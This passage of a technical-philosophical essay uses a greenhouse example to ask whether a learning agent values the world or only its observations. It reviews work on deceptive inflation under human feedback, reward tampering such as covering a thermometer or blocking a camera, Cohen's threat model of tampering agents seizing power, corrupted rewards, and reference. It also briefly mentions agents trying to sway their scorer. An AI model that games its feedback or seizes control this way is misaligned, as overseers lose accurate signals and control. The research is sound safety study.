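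Lang and colleagues assume that each state always produces the same observation. They prove that when training of this kind leads to a policy that isn't truly optimal, and the truly optimal policies don't also look best to the person, the learned policy has at least one of two faults. In "deceptive inflation", the system looks better than it would under the best policy, and the person overestimates it by more. Covering the thermometer is an example. With probability 0.2 the plants are warm anyway and the person values them correctly. With probability 0.8 they are cold, and the person values them at 1 when they are worth 0. The average overestimate rises from 0 under heating to 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. In "overjustification", the system gives up real value so that the person underestimates it less. One of their simulated agents can install a software package silently, which the person prefers, or with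 a long and annoying log. If the person tends to take silence to mean that the agent skipped the job, the agent learns to produce the log.

An algorithm that knew the person's beliefs could try to correct for them. In the greenhouse, the comparisons would show that the suspicious person values a "warm" reading 0.9 more than a "cold" one. Let cold plants with an uncovered thermometer be worth 0. The comparisons then fit a person who values warm plants at 1 and cold plants behind a picture at 0, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. They fit just as well if the person values warm plants at 0 and cold plants behind a picture at 9, because 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. No number of further comparisons can tell these two people apart, but the system should heat the greenhouse for the first and cover the thermometer for the second.

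Lang and colleagues call this leftover uncertainty the ambiguity, and show exactly when it vanishes. It consists of all the changes to the value function that could come from a reward on individual states and would leave every expected value under the person's beliefs the same. In the greenhouse, a designer could remove it by assuming that cold plants are worth the same with or without a picture. The comparisons would then imply that warm plants are worth 1. But to use this assumption, the system has to identify which of its states have equally cold plants, so the designer has resolved the ambiguity by binding.

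Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four settings with a simulated person whose beliefs the algorithm knew. Standard training found the best policy in none of them, and the corrected version found it in three. The theory had predicted some remaining ambiguity in the setting where the corrected version failed. It had also predicted ambiguity in one of the settings where it succeeded, and they attribute that success to luck. They prove that without ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. A harder obstacle is that real people don't have beliefs about the complete state of a complicated environment. Lang and colleagues suggest modeling people's expectations about the features that matter to them, and those features would have to correspond to something in the system's model.

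### Variables that another model must share

All of these strategies would be easier if the person's variable were certain to have a counterpart in the learned model. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that it does under certain conditions. Their theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. It requires that X₁ and X₂ be independent once one knows either agent's hidden variables, a condition that Wentworth and Lorell call mediation.

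Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variables Bob uses, when her variable also satisfies redundancy, which means that either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to determine it. A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close. One can determine the temperature from any sizable region of the gas, and given the temperature, the detailed state of one region gives almost no information about the state of a distant region.

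The two conditions are sufficient because any information that both observations carry must also be in Bob's variables. If each observation determines Alice's variable, then Bob's variables determine it too. Redundancy is also necessary. Bob could use X₁ itself as his hidden variable, because once X₁ is known, learning X₂ reveals nothing more about it. Alice's variable must then be a function of X₁ and, by the same argument, of X₂.

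To apply this to binding, we can treat Alice as the person and Bob as the learned model. If warmth is a natural latent in the person's model, and the learned model meets the theorem's conditions, the learned model must contain enough to determine warmth. This would rule out Hibbard's case where nothing in the model fits the description. If the model later changes, any new model that makes the same predictions about the two observations and explains what they have in common must determine the same variable. De Blanc's agent could therefore expect to still find temperature in its model after converting to quantum physics, even if it no longer found atoms.

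The theorem guarantees only that the counterpart exists. Wentworth and Lorell note that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents, which is hard. Many variables also lack this guarantee. John Smith's health, for example, might depend on a tumor that leaves traces in only one organ. Another model could then explain what the different parts of his body have in common without representing the tumor.

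In practice the conditions hold only approximately, which weakens the guarantee by a bounded amount. Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits of entropy, the uncertainty remaining about a variable. If mediation holds exactly and each observation leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about Alice's variable, Bob's variables leave at most 2ε bits. Errors in mediation add to this bound.

Suppose the plants are equally likely to be warm or cold, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Two walls of the greenhouse have thermometers. Each thermometer is right with probability 0.9, and their errors are independent. X₁ is all the readings from one wall, and X₂ is all the readings from the other.

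| Thermometers on each wall | Uncertainty left by one wall | Most that Bob's variables can leave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 bits | 0.94 bits |
| 5 | 0.043 bits | 0.086 bits |

The guarantee is almost useless with one thermometer on each wall but fairly strong with five. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations this way because their bound gets worse as the number of separate observations increases. In their worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The second batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the first, so the coin's bias determines that result to within about 0.12 bits.

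The choice of observations affects which variable is a natural latent. If X₁ and X₂ are images from two cameras pointed at the same thermometer, the variable that both images reveal is the thermometer's reading. The warmth of the plants is not a natural latent over those images if a picture might be covering the thermometer. To single out the plants, the designer would need observations that depend on them by separate routes, such as a thermometer and the color of the leaves. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents already agree on how to divide up what they observe, so the theorem does not supply this part of the designer's knowledge.

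A small error in bits can also lead to a large error in what the agent does. Suppose someone covers the thermometer so rarely that its reading is wrong about the plants only one time in a thousand. Knowing the reading then leaves only about 0.01 bits of uncertainty about the plants. By this measure, an algorithm that bound "the plants are warm" to the reading would have made a nearly perfect match. But the figure is an average over what usually happens in the greenhouse, and an agent that maximizes the reading has a reason to get the thermometer covered every night.

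## Can evidence settle which world the utility is about?

An algorithm that matches "the plants are warm" to the thermometer's reading makes a mistake that is hard to detect from ordinary data. Whether better data would help depends on how the competing hypotheses differ.

Past percepts are sometimes enough to decide between hypotheses about the world. If one program has the thermometer follow the temperature and another has it stuck on "warm", a single reading of "cold" rules out the second program. Other hypotheses agree about everything so far but disagree about the result of an action the agent hasn't taken. The reading might follow the temperature of the plants or of whatever is in front of the camera, and the agent can tell these apart only if something comes between the plants and the camera. Observationally equivalent programs differ in their internal states but return the same percepts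 for every sequence of actions, so no experiment can separate them. A utility function over internal states can still give them different values.

### The number on the box and the number the camera sees

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, a 2022 paper by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, is about hypotheses that only an intervention can distinguish. Cohen explains the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. He imagines a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The box removes the usual worry that the designers are measuring the wrong thing.

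The agent has to work out where its reward comes from. In what Cohen calls the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box, and in the proximal model, it equals the number the camera records. Both models fit the past data perfectly as long as nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, but they lead to different behavior. An agent that was sure of the distal model would try to improve the world, because it would see no other way to raise its reward. It would act like an agent with a utility function over the world, although its utility function takes only percepts.

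Cohen and Hutter describe a test in an article republished by The Decoder. The agent puts a sheet of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. It then receives the number on the paper as its reward, which refutes the box model.

This test was bound to favor the camera model, because every test of this kind favors the cause closer to the agent. The agent judges its models by how well they predict a percept, and an obstacle anywhere between the box and the agent can change that percept without changing the box. The test doesn't rule out every alternative to the camera model. For example, the reward might equal the number that the text-reading program sends down a wire, and the agent would have to interfere with the wire to find out.

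An agent that values plants would respond to the same experiment only by trusting its thermometer less. The result changes what an agent pursues only if the agent values the percept itself, or if its designers defined its goal as whatever best explains the rewards it has received.

### When the test is worth its cost

Ring and Orseau assumed that their agents had already explored enough to discover the delusion box. Cohen's argument gives a reason why an agent would look for one.

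Suppose that working to improve the world earns a reward of 0.6 per step under both models. Holding up a paper with a 1 on it earns 1 per step under the camera model. Under the box model it earns only 0.5, because the agent has stopped working. The agent has N steps left and gives the camera model probability p. One step with the paper shows which model is true. If the camera model is true, the agent keeps holding up the paper and gains 0.4 at each of the N steps. If not, it loses 0.1 once and goes back to work. The test is worthwhile if

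0.4 · p · N > 0.1 · (1 − p), or p > 1/(4N + 1).

An agent with one step left needs p to be above 0.2. With five steps left, it needs about 0.05, and with a thousand, about 1 in 4,000. An agent that plans far ahead will therefore test a model it thinks is almost certainly false.

Cohen relies on four assumptions to reach this point, and each of them can fail:

| Assumption | An agent for which it could fail |
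|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would | One trained for a narrow task that it can do without such hypotheses |
| It plans rationally and understands the value of information | One that designers have deliberately made pessimistic |
| Its prior does not favor the box model overwhelmingly | A chess program |
| Testing costs little | One that cares only about its next few rewards |

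One hypothesis that could explain a chess program's rewards is that the program gets one whenever it wins. Another is that the program is on a planet where a computer simulates a chess game and sends it a reward after a win. The second hypothesis is much longer, and the program would struggle to test it using only chess moves.

Designers might try to create a similar bias in an agent that acts in the real world by covering the box themselves a few times and pressing a button to mark those rewards as wrong. Cohen replies that the camera model can fit this evidence with an extra clause, so that the reward equals what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. The clause makes the model longer and so less probable, and he leaves open whether designers could add enough such clauses. The formula above suggests that, with a thousand steps left, the clauses would need to add about 12 bits,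 because the box model has to be at least 4,000 times as probable as the camera model to prevent the test. Each doubling of the number of steps requires one more bit.

The interviewers also raise Turner's objection that training on reward need not produce an agent that wants reward. Cohen replies that an agent facing a series of unfamiliar video games has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about what it should be doing, and it can interfere with that observation. He also doubts that a system could get far more reward than any person without trying to. The reply is strong for agents that must discover their goals as they go, but weaker for systems whose goals were fixed during training. Cohen accepts that a chess program might "just want to win", which he regards as another way of saying that it is convinced of the box model. He thinks anyone who expects a capable general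 agent to be like this has to explain where such a strong bias would come from.

The assumption about rational planning fails for an agent that Cohen himself designed with Hutter. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent that judges each action by its worst outcome among the models the agent takes seriously. In the example above, holding up the paper has a worst case of 0.5 and working has a worst case of 0.6, so the agent keeps working. It behaves well because it never collects the evidence that would refute the box model. This works only while the box model is among those it takes seriously, and an accident could rule that model out. If a leaf blew in front of the camera and the reward changed, the agent would have the experiment's result without having chosen to run it.

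Cohen's argument that tampering would lead to catastrophe needs two more assumptions. He assumes that an agent with a rich enough set of actions could probably gain enough power to secure its reward permanently, and that a sufficiently advanced agent would beat people in a contest it is possible to win. Cohen and Hutter expect such an agent to seek all available energy to protect its camera, because more protection always makes the next reward slightly more certain. Cohen doubts that the argument applies to weaker agents, because people would switch off one that tampered without taking over. The agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to influence their scorer without the power to take over, which suggests that they were not planning for long-term reward as his argument requires.

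### Programs that no test can separate

The magic box example has an answer that the agent can find. Observationally equivalent programs do not.

Suppose the greenhouse has a sealed room that affects nothing the agent can perceive. Two programs fit the agent's history. The plants in the sealed room are healthy in the first program, which is 100 bits long, and dried out in the second, which is 103 bits long. The programs are otherwise the same, so they return the same percepts whatever the agent does.

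The prior weights are 2^(−100) and 2^(−103), a ratio of 8 to 1. By Bayes' theorem, the odds after any history h are

8 × P(h | healthy)/P(h | dry) = 8 × 1 = 8.

A percept that contradicts one program contradicts the other too. If the programs make random choices, they give each percept the same probability, so the likelihood ratio is still 1. In both cases, the odds stay at 8 to 1 however many percepts the agent receives.

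Let the agent's utility be 1 if the plants in the sealed room are healthy and 0 if they are dry. Its expected utility is

8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 0 = 8/9.

This number depends only on the utility function and the prior. A longer history won't change it, and the agent would give up no utility for a chance to look, because no observation available to it would show whether the plants are healthy. Heinisch's rewriting into a history-based utility would copy the 8/9 into the value of each history. Hibbard's agent, which keeps only the most probable program, would treat the plants as certainly healthy.

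The three-bit difference depends on the language the programs are written in. In another language, the program with dry plants might be three bits shorter, which would lower the expected utility to 1/9. Enough evidence usually outweighs the choice of language when hypotheses make different predictions, but these two programs make the same predictions, so evidence never outweighs it here.

This need not affect what the agent does. If no action changes anything in the sealed room, every action's expected utility includes the same 8/9, which doesn't change how the actions compare. This is also true if an action changes the utility by the same amount in both programs. The odds can matter only if some action affects the valued state differently in the two programs.

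Suppose the agent can open a valve that floods the sealed room, but cannot perceive the result. If the plants are dry, they recover completely, and the utility rises from 0 to 1. If they are healthy, the flooding harms them a little, and the utility falls from 1 to 0.8.

| Extra length of the program with dry plants | Odds that the plants are healthy | Expected utility, valve closed | Expected utility, valve open |
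|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 8 to 1 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| 2 bits | 4 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

The agent opens the valve if the odds are below 5 to 1, so a single bit of program length determines whether it does. It will never find out whether it made the right choice. An agent with a percept-based utility function doesn't have this problem, because both programs give it the same percepts and therefore the same utility.

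### Rewards that may be wrong

The problem in the sealed room arises whenever an agent uses a signal that might be wrong as evidence of what is valuable. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied an agent that moves between states. Each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1, which the agent should maximize. The agent observes only C_s(Ṙ(s)), where the corruption function C_s can differ from state to state. In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum observed reward.

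"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" first proves that an agent can't learn the true reward if any true reward and any corruption are possible. Every environment then has a twin in which each true reward Ṙ(s) is replaced by 1 − Ṙ(s), and each corruption function undoes this reversal before applying the original corruption. The observed rewards are identical in the two environments, so the agent behaves the same way in both. If it earns a true reward of r in a state of one environment, it earns 1 − r in the same state of the other.

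Suppose that over 100 steps the best policy in the first environment earns 100 and the worst earns 0. A policy that earns 70 there earns only 30 in the twin, where another policy could have earned 100. A policy's regret is the true reward it loses compared with the best policy for that environment, so this policy's regret is 30 in the first environment and 70 in the twin. No policy can keep both regrets below 50. In general, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half the largest that any policy can have.

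The twins are observationally equivalent, and true reward plays the same role here as the plants in the sealed room. The theorem concerns the worst case and does not imply that the robot should consider both twins equally likely. A robot whose prior favors accurate sensors would stay in the shower, and one whose prior favors faulty readings there would leave, but both would be choosing based on their priors. As Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, the result isn't surprising, because allowing every kind of corruption removes any connection between the observed and the true reward.

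The next result matters more for world-directed utility because it shows that agents can fail even when corruption is limited. It covers both an agent that maximizes observed reward and one that maximizes expected true reward, using observed reward only as evidence. Both can suffer nearly the worst possible regret even if at most two states are corrupt, the agent can move freely between states, and high rewards are common.

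For example, suppose ten states show rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. After visiting them all, the agent that cares about true reward settles in the state that shows 1, because it considers an accurate reading more likely than a false one. But the same readings would appear if that state were really worth 0.1 and the one that shows 0.1 were worth 1. In that world, the agent gets 0.9 less than it could at every step and never sees anything that would make it move. It has the right goal and treats the signal as evidence, but no observation available to it distinguishes the two worlds.

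### Letting states report on each other

In these examples, the agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it has no other evidence to contradict a report that overstates the reward. Everitt and colleagues propose "decoupled" feedback, in which an agent in one state can also receive reports about the rewards of other states.

Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them is corrupt. In the ordinary arrangement, each state reports only its own reward. If the first reports 0 and the second reports 1, the true rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1, because either report might be false. If instead each state reports on both, and both report 0 for the first and 1 for the second, the agent can be sure that these are the true rewards, because they could be wrong only if both states were corrupt.

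More generally, let q be the largest number of states that could be corrupt. The agent can learn the true reward of every state if it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. With more than 2q reports, the majority must be right. So if at most one room gives false reports, three rooms are enough, provided each reports on the plants in all three. Under these conditions, the average regret per step of the agent that maximizes expected true reward approaches zero.

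The remedy works only if corruption is limited, and the agent cannot establish that limit from the reports. If every state were corrupt in a consistent way, the reports would agree and all be wrong. Designers have to supply the limit themselves, perhaps by making a laboratory so secure that they can treat evaluations given there as accurate.

Some ways of teaching an agent fit these conditions better than others. Stories can describe almost any situation, and an agent can hear them in many places. People can also evaluate any situation for the agent while it is back in the laboratory. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent infers the reward from a person's actions, is more limited because the agent sees only what the person does in the current state.

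Some researchers had argued that such an agent would have no reason to falsify its observations, since it uses them only as evidence. Everitt and colleagues answer with an example in which the agent always sees the person trying to stay in a certain state, and the person succeeds half the time. The person may want to stay but be unable to do so reliably, or may want to leave, succeed half the time, and have each attempt misperceived by the agent as an attempt to stay. Both explanations predict the same observations. If the agent considers misperception less likely, it concludes that the person likes the state, and the agent stays there. This produces the maximum regret if the person wants to leave.

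An agent can also limit the damage without finding out which states are corrupt. A quantilizing agent picks a state at random from those with high observed rewards, instead of taking the highest. If at most 0.1 percent of states are corrupt and high rewards are common, a suitable cutoff keeps its average regret at or below about 0.06. It will probably avoid the shower, but only because many other states also have high observed rewards.

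### When every hypothesis is false

So far we have assumed that the true program is among those the agent considers, even if the agent cannot identify it. A real agent's hypotheses may not include a true program. AIXI considers only computable environments, but AIXI itself is not computable, so a world that contained AIXI would not be among its hypotheses.

This is the basis of an objection to Mennen's utility functions over programs. The proposal works if the environment is one of the programs and lies entirely outside the agent. In a world at least as complex as the agent, the mixture of programs can still predict percepts better than any computable method, but the utility function receives only the states of programs that approximate the world. The agent selected those programs for predicting its percepts, so it has no reason to expect them to be accurate about anything else that affects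 utility.

Suppose an agent has two false models of the greenhouse. The first describes the thermometer in detail but assumes the plants are at the same temperature as its casing, and it assigns each actual reading a probability of 0.99 on average. The second describes the plants correctly but the thermometer crudely, and it assigns each reading a probability of 0.95. After 200 readings, the evidence favors the first model by a factor of about 3,800. If the casing warms up faster than the leaves, the agent becomes increasingly confident in the model that overstates its utility.

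The objection would fail if models with similar predictions always gave similar utilities, because better predictions would then bring better estimates of utility. But that is most of what the designer needed to establish. The sealed room is a counterexample, since its two programs make exactly the same predictions but have utilities of 1 and 0. A designer could try to make the assumption more reasonable by giving the agent more kinds of evidence about the plants. For example, a camera that measured leaf temperature would provide evidence against the model that confuses leaves with the casing.

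Wyeth and Hutter mention that one can use AIXI's mixture as an effective method of combining predictors without believing that any program in it is true. This is sensible for prediction, but it undermines a utility over internal states, because if a program is only a tool for forecasting readings, its variable for the plants need not describe any plants. The same problem affects their proposal to replace a single probability distribution with a set of them, which researchers sometimes recommend when the truth may lie outside the hypotheses. Their sets contain distributions over histories, so they can represent uncertainty about the next reading but don't represent the sealed room. They also concede that ignorance alone does not justify planning for the worst distribution in the set.

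### An agent inside the world it models

An agent that belongs to the world it models has to explain its own actions as well as its percepts. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* examines the most direct way to build this into AIXI, "joint AIXI", which uses one universal prior over the sequence of actions and percepts, as if the same rules produced both. Ordinary AIXI takes its actions as given and evaluates programs only by the percepts they return.

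The change can make the agent worse at learning very simple environments. Suppose each percept is a copy of the action just taken. One hypothesis has this rule right but gives each action a probability of 1/2. Another correctly predicts the action 1 every time with certainty, but gives the correct percept a probability of only 0.9. After ten actions of 1, the first hypothesis has given the whole sequence a probability of 1/1,024, and the second has given it 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Joint AIXI would shift its weight toward the second hypothesis by a factor of about 357 because it predicts the agent's actions better, even though it is the worse model of the environment.

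The full prior also contains programs that get both the actions and the percepts right, as long as some program can compute the actions. The failure can therefore occur only if no program can compute the action sequence. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* uses an earlier theorem to show that for some such sequence, joint AIXI's prior gives the correct percepts a probability that falls toward zero. Ordinary AIXI's prior always gives them at least a fixed positive probability.

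In the theorem, an adversary can choose the actions, but joint AIXI chooses its own, and nobody knows whether it would ever choose a sequence of actions that misleads it. The agent can also rescale the prior's probabilities for the next symbol to make up for programs that stop producing output. With this small change, it learns to predict any deterministic environment, even when an adversary chooses the actions. Wyeth and Hutter think this result is unlikely to extend to environments with randomness, but the question is open.

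A more thorough repair, known as reflective AIXI, lets the agent's hypotheses include the true one again. It gives the environment programs access to a "reflective oracle", a device that answers questions about machines that can consult the same device. The agent is then no harder to compute than the worlds it considers, so one of its hypotheses can describe a world that contains it. Reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, so it is a poor guide to how a real agent would model itself. And having a true hypothesis ensures only that the agent can learn to predict its percepts. If the greenhouse has a sealed room, the agent's beliefs about the plants inside still depend on its prior.

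## Do variables in an agent's model refer to anything outside it?

In an environment program, "the plants" are just a variable that is 1 or 0, and people call it that because of what they take it to stand for. In his first example, Hibbard distinguishes the hidden variable in the environment, r, from the variable in the agent's learned model, r′. The utility is 1 when the agent's guess equals r′, which he notes is the variable in the model "rather than the variable in the actual environment".

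His remark raises a worry about world-directed utility in general. The function u(h, z) takes a history and a sequence of model states as inputs, not the greenhouse itself. If an agent that maximizes a function of its readings cares about its readings, then an agent that maximizes a function of its model's states would seem to care about its model. Hibbard would then have replaced one thing inside the agent with another, and the agent would still not care about the plants.

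### Caring about the model or caring by means of it

If the agent cared about its model, it might change the model instead of heating the plants. Suppose the greenhouse agent can write "warm" to the memory cell that stores its current estimate. Like Hibbard's agent, it scores every future with its present program, which predicts that writing to the cell won't affect the plants. Writing is therefore worth 0.2, the same as covering the thermometer, and heating is worth 0.8, so the agent heats. It would prefer to write to the cell only if its utility function referred to a variable for the cell itself, or if it scored the future with the model it would have later.

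A utility that an agent computes with a model need not be about the model. For example, a navigator pencils a ship's position on a chart and steers until the mark reaches the harbor. The navigator could erase the mark and redraw it at the harbor, but that wouldn't move the ship, which is what the navigator wants. Philosophers usually draw the comparison with beliefs. A brain computes the belief that it is raining, but the belief is about the weather.

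This reply is right, but it shows only that the variable could stand for the plants. The pencil mark stands for a ship because of how navigators use charts. Something else has to connect the plants to a variable that a learning algorithm produced and nobody labeled. Matching a description to the variable does not connect it to the plants, because the description and the variable are both inside the agent.

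Philosophers have several theories of what makes a mental state be about one thing rather than another. Two kinds of agent are good tests of these theories. One is in a delusion box run by somebody else, where a computer simulates a greenhouse and sends the agent camera images. It may have entered the box after learning its model in a real greenhouse, or it may have spent its whole life in the box. The other is in a real greenhouse, but its model wrongly assumes that the leaves are always at the same temperature as the thermometer's casing.

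### Whatever fits the description

Bertrand Russell and, later, Grover Maxwell held that we refer to things we do not perceive by describing how they relate to things we do perceive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* explains how Maxwell used a method of Frank Ramsey's to make this precise. One replaces each term for something unobserved in a theory with a variable, then claims that something satisfies the result. A small theory of the greenhouse might be "Heating usually makes the plants warm, and when the plants are warm, the thermometer reads 'warm'." Its Ramsey sentence is "There is some condition X such that heating usually produces X, and when X holds, the thermometer reads 'warm'."

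A descriptive account of reference suits formal agents because a learned program already specifies how its unlabeled variables respond to actions and produce percepts. On this account, each variable refers to whatever in the world behaves as the program specifies.

In the greenhouse with the wrong model, the casing fits the description better than the leaves do, so the variable refers to the casing. The agent is not wrong about the leaves, because it has no beliefs about them. In the box, the computer has a register (a place in its memory) that changes when the agent sends the command to heat and that determines the next image. The register fits the description perfectly, so an agent that has spent its life in the box would have true beliefs about the register and would value the register being set to 1. The variable of the agent that entered late would also refer to the register. It would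 stop referring to plants when the engineers switched on the box, although nothing in the agent had changed. In a cruder box that showed "warm" whatever the agent did, nothing would fit the description, so the variable would refer to nothing.

These verdicts make it too hard for the agent to be mistaken, because whatever makes its predictions come true counts as the referent of X. A designer could add to the description that X is a condition of tomato plants, but then a variable for tomato plants needs a referent too. If that variable also refers by description, the same problem arises for it.

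### What the agent learned the variable from

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content*, Saul Kripke argued in 1972 that what names and natural-kind terms refer to depends partly on causes and history outside the speaker. On a causal account, what a variable in the agent's model refers to would depend on what causes its values.

The simplest version, on which a state represents cats if and only if cats always cause it, cannot account for mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and believes there is a cat. Since a fox caused the belief, beliefs of that type must represent "a cat or a small fox", which makes Joan's belief true. In the greenhouse, both warm plants and a picture over the thermometer can set the variable to "warm", so the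 variable would represent "the plants are warm or there is a picture over the thermometer". A utility function over that condition gives 0.8 for heating and 1 for covering the thermometer, the same values as the utility function over readings. This theory of reference is therefore too crude to distinguish the two designs from the start of the discussion.

The usual repair is to count only what causes the state under suitable conditions, and for Hibbard's agent the obvious candidate is the training period. If nobody covered the thermometer before training ended, pictures were not among the causes that fix the reference. An agent that enters the box after training still refers to plants and is wrong when they are cold, but an agent trained in the box refers to the register, because the register caused its training images.

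A causal account also tolerates errors better than a descriptive one. If the agent's model has the plants cooling twice as fast as they do, perhaps nothing in the greenhouse fits the description, but the agent can still be wrong about the plants because it learned the variable from them. But if the thermometer hangs beside the plants, the leaves don't affect its readings, so the variable refers to the casing on the causal account too.

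If the thermometer were clipped to a leaf, the leaf would warm the casing, the casing would move the needle, and the needle would change the image. All of these would have caused the variable to change during training, and the causal account gives no reason to pick the leaf over the others as what the variable refers to.

Another open question is how long an agent's original training determines what its variables refer to. An agent that learned its model in a greenhouse still seems to be thinking about plants after a day in the box. This is much less clear after ten years, when it has relearned most of its model from the computer's images. What the variable tracks has gradually become different from what the agent first learned it from.

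### What the variable is for

In teleological theories of content, or teleosemantics, what a state represents depends on its function, usually what it was selected for. A thing can fail to perform its function and still have it. For example, a damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin, even if it no longer can. Likewise, a variable could have the function of tracking the plants' warmth even when its value is wrong.

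In Fred Dretske's version, a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. He saw that this version has the same problem as the thermometer's needle. Certain ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that point them toward magnetic north, which leads them down to sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. Someone with a bar magnet can lead them up to their deaths. In that case, the magnets have misled the bacteria if their function is to indicate low oxygen, but have worked perfectly if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Natural selection doesn't settle which function they have, because selection for one was also selection for the other.

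Dretske proposed in 1986 that a creature represents the distant condition only if it can learn any number of new ways to detect it. An agent with only a thermometer does not meet this requirement. If it can also see leaf color, its variable might still represent "the needle is high or the leaves are green". But if it can keep finding new kinds of evidence, there is no fixed list of nearer causes for the variable to represent. Philosophers disagree about whether this solves the problem, and the proposal seems to imply that innate perception has no content.

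Ruth Millikan asks instead what uses the representation. A frog's visual system produces a signal, and its prey-catching system responds by darting out the tongue. This feeds the frog only if the signal coincides with food, so the signal means that there is food, even though light on the retina is a nearer cause. In the greenhouse, the learning algorithm produces the variable and the planner uses it. Suppose the designers built many versions of the agent and kept the ones whose plants survived. Warming the casing doesn't keep plants alive, so those planners succeeded because the variable matched the temperature of the leaves, and the variable therefore represents the leaves. An agent that enters the box late is then mistaken about the leaves. So is an agent with the wrong model, provided that the leaves and casing were at similar temperatures often enough for the plants to survive.

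Most people would want these verdicts, but they depend on which selection process counts. Hibbard's agent also selects its own model, based on how well the model predicts percepts, and that process would keep a variable that tracked the casing. Selection by the designers and selection by the learning algorithm can therefore give the same variable different contents. In the tomato gridworld, training strengthened whatever raised the number of tomatoes that looked watered. A variable that survived for that reason would represent looking watered, regardless of what Leike and his colleagues intended.

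The theory also allows a variable to represent something the agent has never experienced, because Millikan lets new items inherit functions from the mechanisms that produce them. If designers had perfected a learning algorithm in real greenhouses and then started a new agent in a delusion box, its variable might represent the warmth of plants it had never had contact with. If they had instead developed the algorithm in the simulation, the register would be a better candidate for what the variable represents.

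In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Abram Demski keeps the main idea but does not require biology. He takes the meaning of something to be what it has been optimized to reflect, whether the optimizer is natural selection, a person or a training algorithm. He then asks whether the optimization must actually have happened. Suppose a perfectly formed man assembles by chance in a swamp. If meaning requires a history of optimization, Swampman's thoughts mean nothing at first, though Demski suggests that they might soon acquire meaning as Swampman's brain starts to correct them against what he sees. If meaning requires only a structure that can be predicted well by treating it as optimized, his thoughts are meaningful immediately, but so is a cloud of gas whose atoms happen to spell "1+1=2".

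David Papineau answers that a theory of meaning, like the theory that water is H₂O, has to cover only the world we live in. The example is less far-fetched for software, because a copy of an agent's program has the same structure however it came about. James Diacoumis, whose comment prompted Demski's post, objects that relying on structure abandons what made the theory teleological. It also gives up the means of distinguishing the greenhouse from the box, because the agent has the same structure in both. If the variable refers to plants in one and to a register in the other, the difference must come from outside the agent.

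### One program in two worlds

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, argued that this is how reference works. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours, people included, except that the liquid they call "water" is a different compound, XYZ. A person on Earth who says "water" refers to H₂O, while their duplicate refers to XYZ. Putnam concluded that meanings "ain't in the head". He was writing about words, but philosophers have widely applied his argument to thoughts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content*.

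Narrow content depends only on what is inside the individual, while wide content also depends on the surroundings. When the two people on Earth and Twin Earth think about "water", their thoughts have different wide contents. Any content the thoughts share is narrow, and philosophers dispute whether narrow content exists. Externalism, the view that surroundings help fix content, is the more popular position, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* lists David Chalmers and Gabriel Segal among those who have developed versions of narrow content.

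Suppose two copies of a formal agent run the same program with the same prior, one in a greenhouse and the other in a simulation that returns the same images as the greenhouse for every sequence of actions. The two copies would have the same histories, so they would have the same beliefs and take the same actions.

| | Greenhouse | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility of heating | 0.8 | 0.8 |
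| Narrow content of the variable | The condition that heating usually produces and that a reading of "warm" reveals | The same |
| Wide content, if training fixes it | The plants are warm | The register is 1 |
| Wide content, if the designers' earlier selection in greenhouses fixes it | The plants are warm | The plants are warm |

The copy in the simulation is always deceived in the last row, because there are no plants, but it is never deceived in the row above. The agent's calculation does not distinguish these possibilities. The sealed room was different because the agent had conflicting hypotheses and its odds stayed at 8 to 1. Here, even if the agent were certain of a single program, that would not settle what the program's variable stood for.

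*In Defence of Narrow Mindedness* (1999) argues that states identified only by their computational role can explain what an agent does, even when we describe what needs explaining in terms of the agent's surroundings. The narrow content in the table is enough to explain why both copies send the command to heat. To explain why some tomatoes survived the night, we have to mention the greenhouse, but we don't need to redescribe the agent's internal states.

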